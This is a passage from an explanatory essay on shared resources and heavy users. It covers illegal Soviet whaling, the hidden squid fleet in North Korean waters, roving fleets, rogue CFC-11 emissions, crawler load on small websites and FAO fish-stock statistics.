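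### Inspectors who answered to the whalers' ministry

Soviet whalers earned a bonus of 25–60% of their salary if they met the state's production target. Planners often set each year's target at what the fleet had achieved the year before, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. In 1966 the fleet *Dalniy Vostok* killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them in violation of the rules, and four of its catcher ships still missed their targets.

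The inspectors on Soviet whaling fleets worked for the state. In 1968 they tried to stop *Dalniy Vostok* from hunting undersized sperm whales. A senior official then sent a telegram telling them to work with the captains to meet the target, and the fleet began killing undersized whales on a large scale. In the lasting commons that Ostrom studied, by contrast, monitors answered to the people who shared the resource.

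International observers joined the fleets in 1972, and Ivashchenko and Clapham date the end of large-scale illegal catches to that year. The observers came too late for humpbacks. The Soviet humpback catch had already fallen from 12,945 in 1959–60 to 929 in 1967–68 and two in 1968–69. The commission had fully protected southern humpbacks in 1963, but Soviet fleets killed nearly 5,000 more after that, so scarcity probably did more than the rules to end the hunt.

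*Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that some illegal catches continued even with observers on board. *What's the catch?* explains that observers could be distracted or collude, and that one person cannot watch the deck for 24 hours.

### Squid in North Korean waters

Satellites can now find a hidden fleet while it is still fishing, whereas whale researchers had to wait for the archives to open. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, combined four kinds of satellite data on the waters between the Koreas, Japan and Russia. One was the position signals that some ships broadcast to avoid collisions, but many ships in this fleet did not send them. Radar detects ships at night and through cloud, a low-light sensor picks up the lamps that crews use to attract squid, and detailed photographs show what kind of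 boat is fishing. Park and colleagues traced the ships that did broadcast back to Chinese ports.

Global Fishing Watch's *Report Exposes Rampant Illegal Fishing in North Korean Waters* states that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fished illegally in those waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018, probably in violation of United Nations sanctions. Over the two years the fleet caught an estimated 164,000 tonnes of Pacific flying squid, about as much as Japan and South Korea caught together. The catch was worth over $440 million.

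The word "minority" fits this case poorly. The fleet took about half of the combined catch of the three groups, not counting the North Korean and Russian catch. Park and colleagues also found about 3,000 small North Korean boats fishing in Russian waters, mostly illegally. The large Chinese vessels were fewer than a quarter of the boats that broke the rules. Global Fishing Watch's *Illuminating dark fishing in North Korea* suggests that the small boats, which were wooden and not meant for long voyages, went to Russian waters because they could not compete with the industrial fleet at home. In the models with imitation, heavy users spread their behaviour by earning more, but here they may have spread illegal fishing by pushing others off their own grounds.

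Catches in Japanese and South Korean waters have fallen. A large hidden catch from the same squid population is an obvious possible cause, but not the only one. The squid live for about a year, so each season depends heavily on how well the last generation bred and on sea conditions. Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis* notes that a once-in-a-century heat wave affected the catch in 2018. Without an independent count of the squid, nobody can separate the effect of the fleet from that of warm water.

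The same analysis found about 50% fewer vessels in the peak months of 2020 than in previous years. The fleet's catch dropped to about 53,000 tonnes, compared with an average of 82,000 a year in 2017 and 2018. The study appeared in July 2020 and attracted international attention, which may have contributed to the decline. But North Korea had also closed its borders because of the pandemic, and poor fishing gives crews a reason to stay at home, as in Gordon's model. One season of data is not enough to tell which of these mattered most.

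### Fleets that move on

The North Korean boats stood to lose their home fishing ground, but a fleet that can always go somewhere else has less reason to leave fish uncaught. In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) borrowed the term "roving bandits" from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared warlords who plunder a place and leave with those who settle and so benefit when their subjects prosper. Berkes and colleagues argue that mobile fleets serving distant markets can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond.

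In the fish war model, a fleet that won't return to a bay next year has a discount factor of zero there, however patient its owners are about money. Suppose ten bays have ten resident boats each, and a roving fleet of ten boats visits one bay a year and empties it. The rovers are 9% of all boats but half of the boats in the bay they are visiting. A critical share calculated for the whole coast would badly understate the danger, because each bay is a separate stock.

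Total landings would also hide the damage. If each bay holds 100 tonnes, the rovers land 100 tonnes every year for ten years. After five years their catch has not changed, although half of the bays are empty. Berkes and colleagues warn, in passages reproduced in *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), that small local stocks may vanish before anyone notices a problem. They want institutions to restrain harvesting before a resource is at risk, including rights that give local people a stake in the stock's long-term health.

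Their best-known example is the green sea urchin of Maine. Japanese sushi markets began buying it in the mid-1980s, and catches peaked in 1993 and then fell steeply, according to Eilperin (2006), in *Fisheries being plundered, researchers say*. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries* describes similar booms and busts in the state's sea cucumbers and young eels. In the urchin fishery, it was mostly the buyers who moved from coast to coast. They turned to Maine after exhausting supplies elsewhere, and people there had a strong incentive to sell while the price lasted. The idea of a non-conserving minority is hard to apply when most harvesters face the same high price.

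The state tried to manage the urchin fishery jointly with harvesters, but the effort failed. A similar arrangement works reasonably well for lobsters on the same coast. One difference is that authority over lobsters is divided roughly along the areas that local groups of lobster fishers already regard as theirs. This may help explain the different outcomes, but the two fisheries also differ in the animals' biology and in how suddenly demand arrived.

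### A banned gas and the region it came from

In one case, the others found a rogue source of CFC-11 and largely shut it down. Manufacturers used this gas in refrigeration and insulating foam until scientists found that such gases destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. The shared resource here is the ozone layer, which recovers slowly as chlorine leaves the atmosphere, and heavy use means emitting the gas rather than taking anything out.

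The concentration of CFC-11 should have fallen faster each year after 2010, but by 2013 its decline had slowed. NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives these estimates in its *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China | Eastern China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
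| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7.2 | 13% |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 | 15 | 21% |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 | 10% |

Eastern China never emitted more than about a fifth of the world's CFC-11, and most of the rest leaks from old foams and cooling equipment. But the region accounted for at least 40–60% of the increase in global emissions. Researchers traced polluted air at two stations in eastern Asia back along the winds, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

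Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that emissions fell by 26% between those two years. They attribute this mainly to tighter enforcement in China and elsewhere after scientists reported the problem in 2018. The drop came before the pandemic, so the pandemic's economic slump does not explain it. They also corrected for changes in atmospheric circulation, which can look like changes in emissions and had exaggerated the 2014 jump.

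Chinese inspectors found far less production than the air measurements implied. Eastern China accounts for 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 points, and researchers have not identified the other sources because the monitoring stations do not cover every region. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11*, report that emissions of related chemicals fell one to two years before those of CFC-11. Production in eastern China may therefore have started falling before the public report, so the report was probably not the only cause.

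The damage should be small if the reductions last. The illicit gas still trapped in foams will keep leaking for years, but Montzka and colleagues estimate that it will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine from all long-lived gases. Continued production at the earlier rate would have added at least five times as much by 2100.

The whaling commission relied on figures that the whalers supplied, and a false report left no obvious trace. Countries also reported their own CFC production, and those reports put it at zero. But the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so instruments on remote islands can measure the total regardless of what countries report. Enforcement was also easier for CFCs because one government had authority over the factories that mattered most, whereas the only government with authority over the Soviet whaling fleets was the one sending them.

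A web server recovers from overuse much faster than the ozone layer. In 2025, operators of small websites reported that automated crawlers, many collecting text for AI companies, were overloading their servers. Suppose a server can deliver 100 pages a second. A thousand readers who each open one page a minute use about 17 of these, while two crawlers that each request 50 pages a second use all 100. Those two visitors, 0.2% of the total, make the site unusable for everyone. Full capacity returns moments after the crawlers leave, but the operators still have to pay for the traffic and spend hours telling crawlers from readers so that they can block the crawlers.

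### Overfished stocks and managed ones

The 2026 report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) covers 2,665 of the world's fish stocks. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that 37.6% of them are overfished. The share fished sustainably fell from 64.5% in 2021 to 62.4% in 2023, though Down To Earth's *India world's number two fish producer, tops inland catches* (2026) notes that the FAO attributes part of the decline to changes in its methods.

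An overfished stock is, roughly, one well below the size that gives its maximum sustainable yield, and it has not necessarily collapsed. In the lake with proportional catches and two heavy boats, the stock settles at 300 tonnes instead of 500, so it would count as overfished even though it lasts indefinitely.

Overfished stocks supply only 27.4% of the landings that the FAO assessed, because larger stocks tend to have better management. Regular assessments are worth the expense for valuable fish such as tuna, but their cost would be crippling for a cheap fish such as sardinella off Senegal. According to Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, the share of FAO-monitored stocks that are sustainable ranges from all 15 in the Antarctic to 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. About 91% of tuna stocks are sustainable.

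Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, compares overfishing to withdrawing more than the interest on savings (UN News, 2025). He told Mongabay that people too readily blame illegal fishing, and that "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries". If he is right, most overfished stocks are suffering from permitted or unregulated fishing by many boats, and a rule-breaking minority is a smaller part of the problem. The FAO's figures don't show whether he is right, because they count stocks, not users.

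The evidence that management works is fairly strong. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) compiled trends for scientifically assessed stocks that supply half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, their abundance was rising and had reached the levels managers aim for. In regions with less developed management, harvest rates were three times as high and abundance was about half that of the assessed stocks. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* describes the steps of effective management as collecting data and assessing stocks, then limiting fishing, then enforcing the limits.

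The FAO's figures are consistent with this, since both results would appear if assessed stocks were recovering while unassessed ones declined. The comparison between regions still can't prove that management caused the whole difference, because countries that can afford stock assessments can usually also afford to pay boat owners to stop fishing and to offer fishers other work. The rising trend within the assessed stocks is better evidence, because it compares each stock with its own past.

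### No control group, hidden catches and famous collapses

There is no record of the Southern Ocean without Soviet whaling, so the closest substitute is to compare the two sides of Australia. In the west, Soviet whalers killed about 6,300 humpbacks in two seasons, and in 1959 the shore stations caught 60% of their quota. In the east, they killed about 20,400 in two seasons, and in 1962 the stations caught 23% of theirs. The larger kill preceded the larger shortfall, which supports the view that Soviet whaling caused both shortfalls. But the two sides had different quotas and histories of legal whaling, and two cases leave room for other explanations. Studies that compare many commons, such as the one of 49 Ethiopian forest groups, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

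Hidden catches distort fishery records and are hard to correct for. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* found that 72–76% of the industrial fishing it mapped did not appear in public tracking systems. Much of this fishing is legal, but the untracked vessels are not a random sample. According to *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, the largest recent cases of illegal fishing involved fleets that mostly did not broadcast their positions, so estimates based on public tracking will usually understate what heavy users take.

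Unreported catches also mislead biologists about the stock. If whales disappear faster than the reported catch can explain, a biologist who trusts the reports will conclude that whales breed more slowly than they do. Estimates of the original population depend on the true catches too, so Clapham and colleagues' reconstruction of them is useful for more than assigning blame.

The last problem is that people write about collapses more often than about fisheries that survive their heavy users. Suppose that 100 fisheries each have a small group of heavy users, and that 20 of the fisheries collapse. If researchers publish studies of 15 of the collapses and only four of the 80 survivors, then 15 of the 19 published cases, or 79%, are collapses, although the true rate is 20%. The database of assessed stocks, by contrast, probably understates collapse, because governments mostly assess stocks they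 are already trying to protect.
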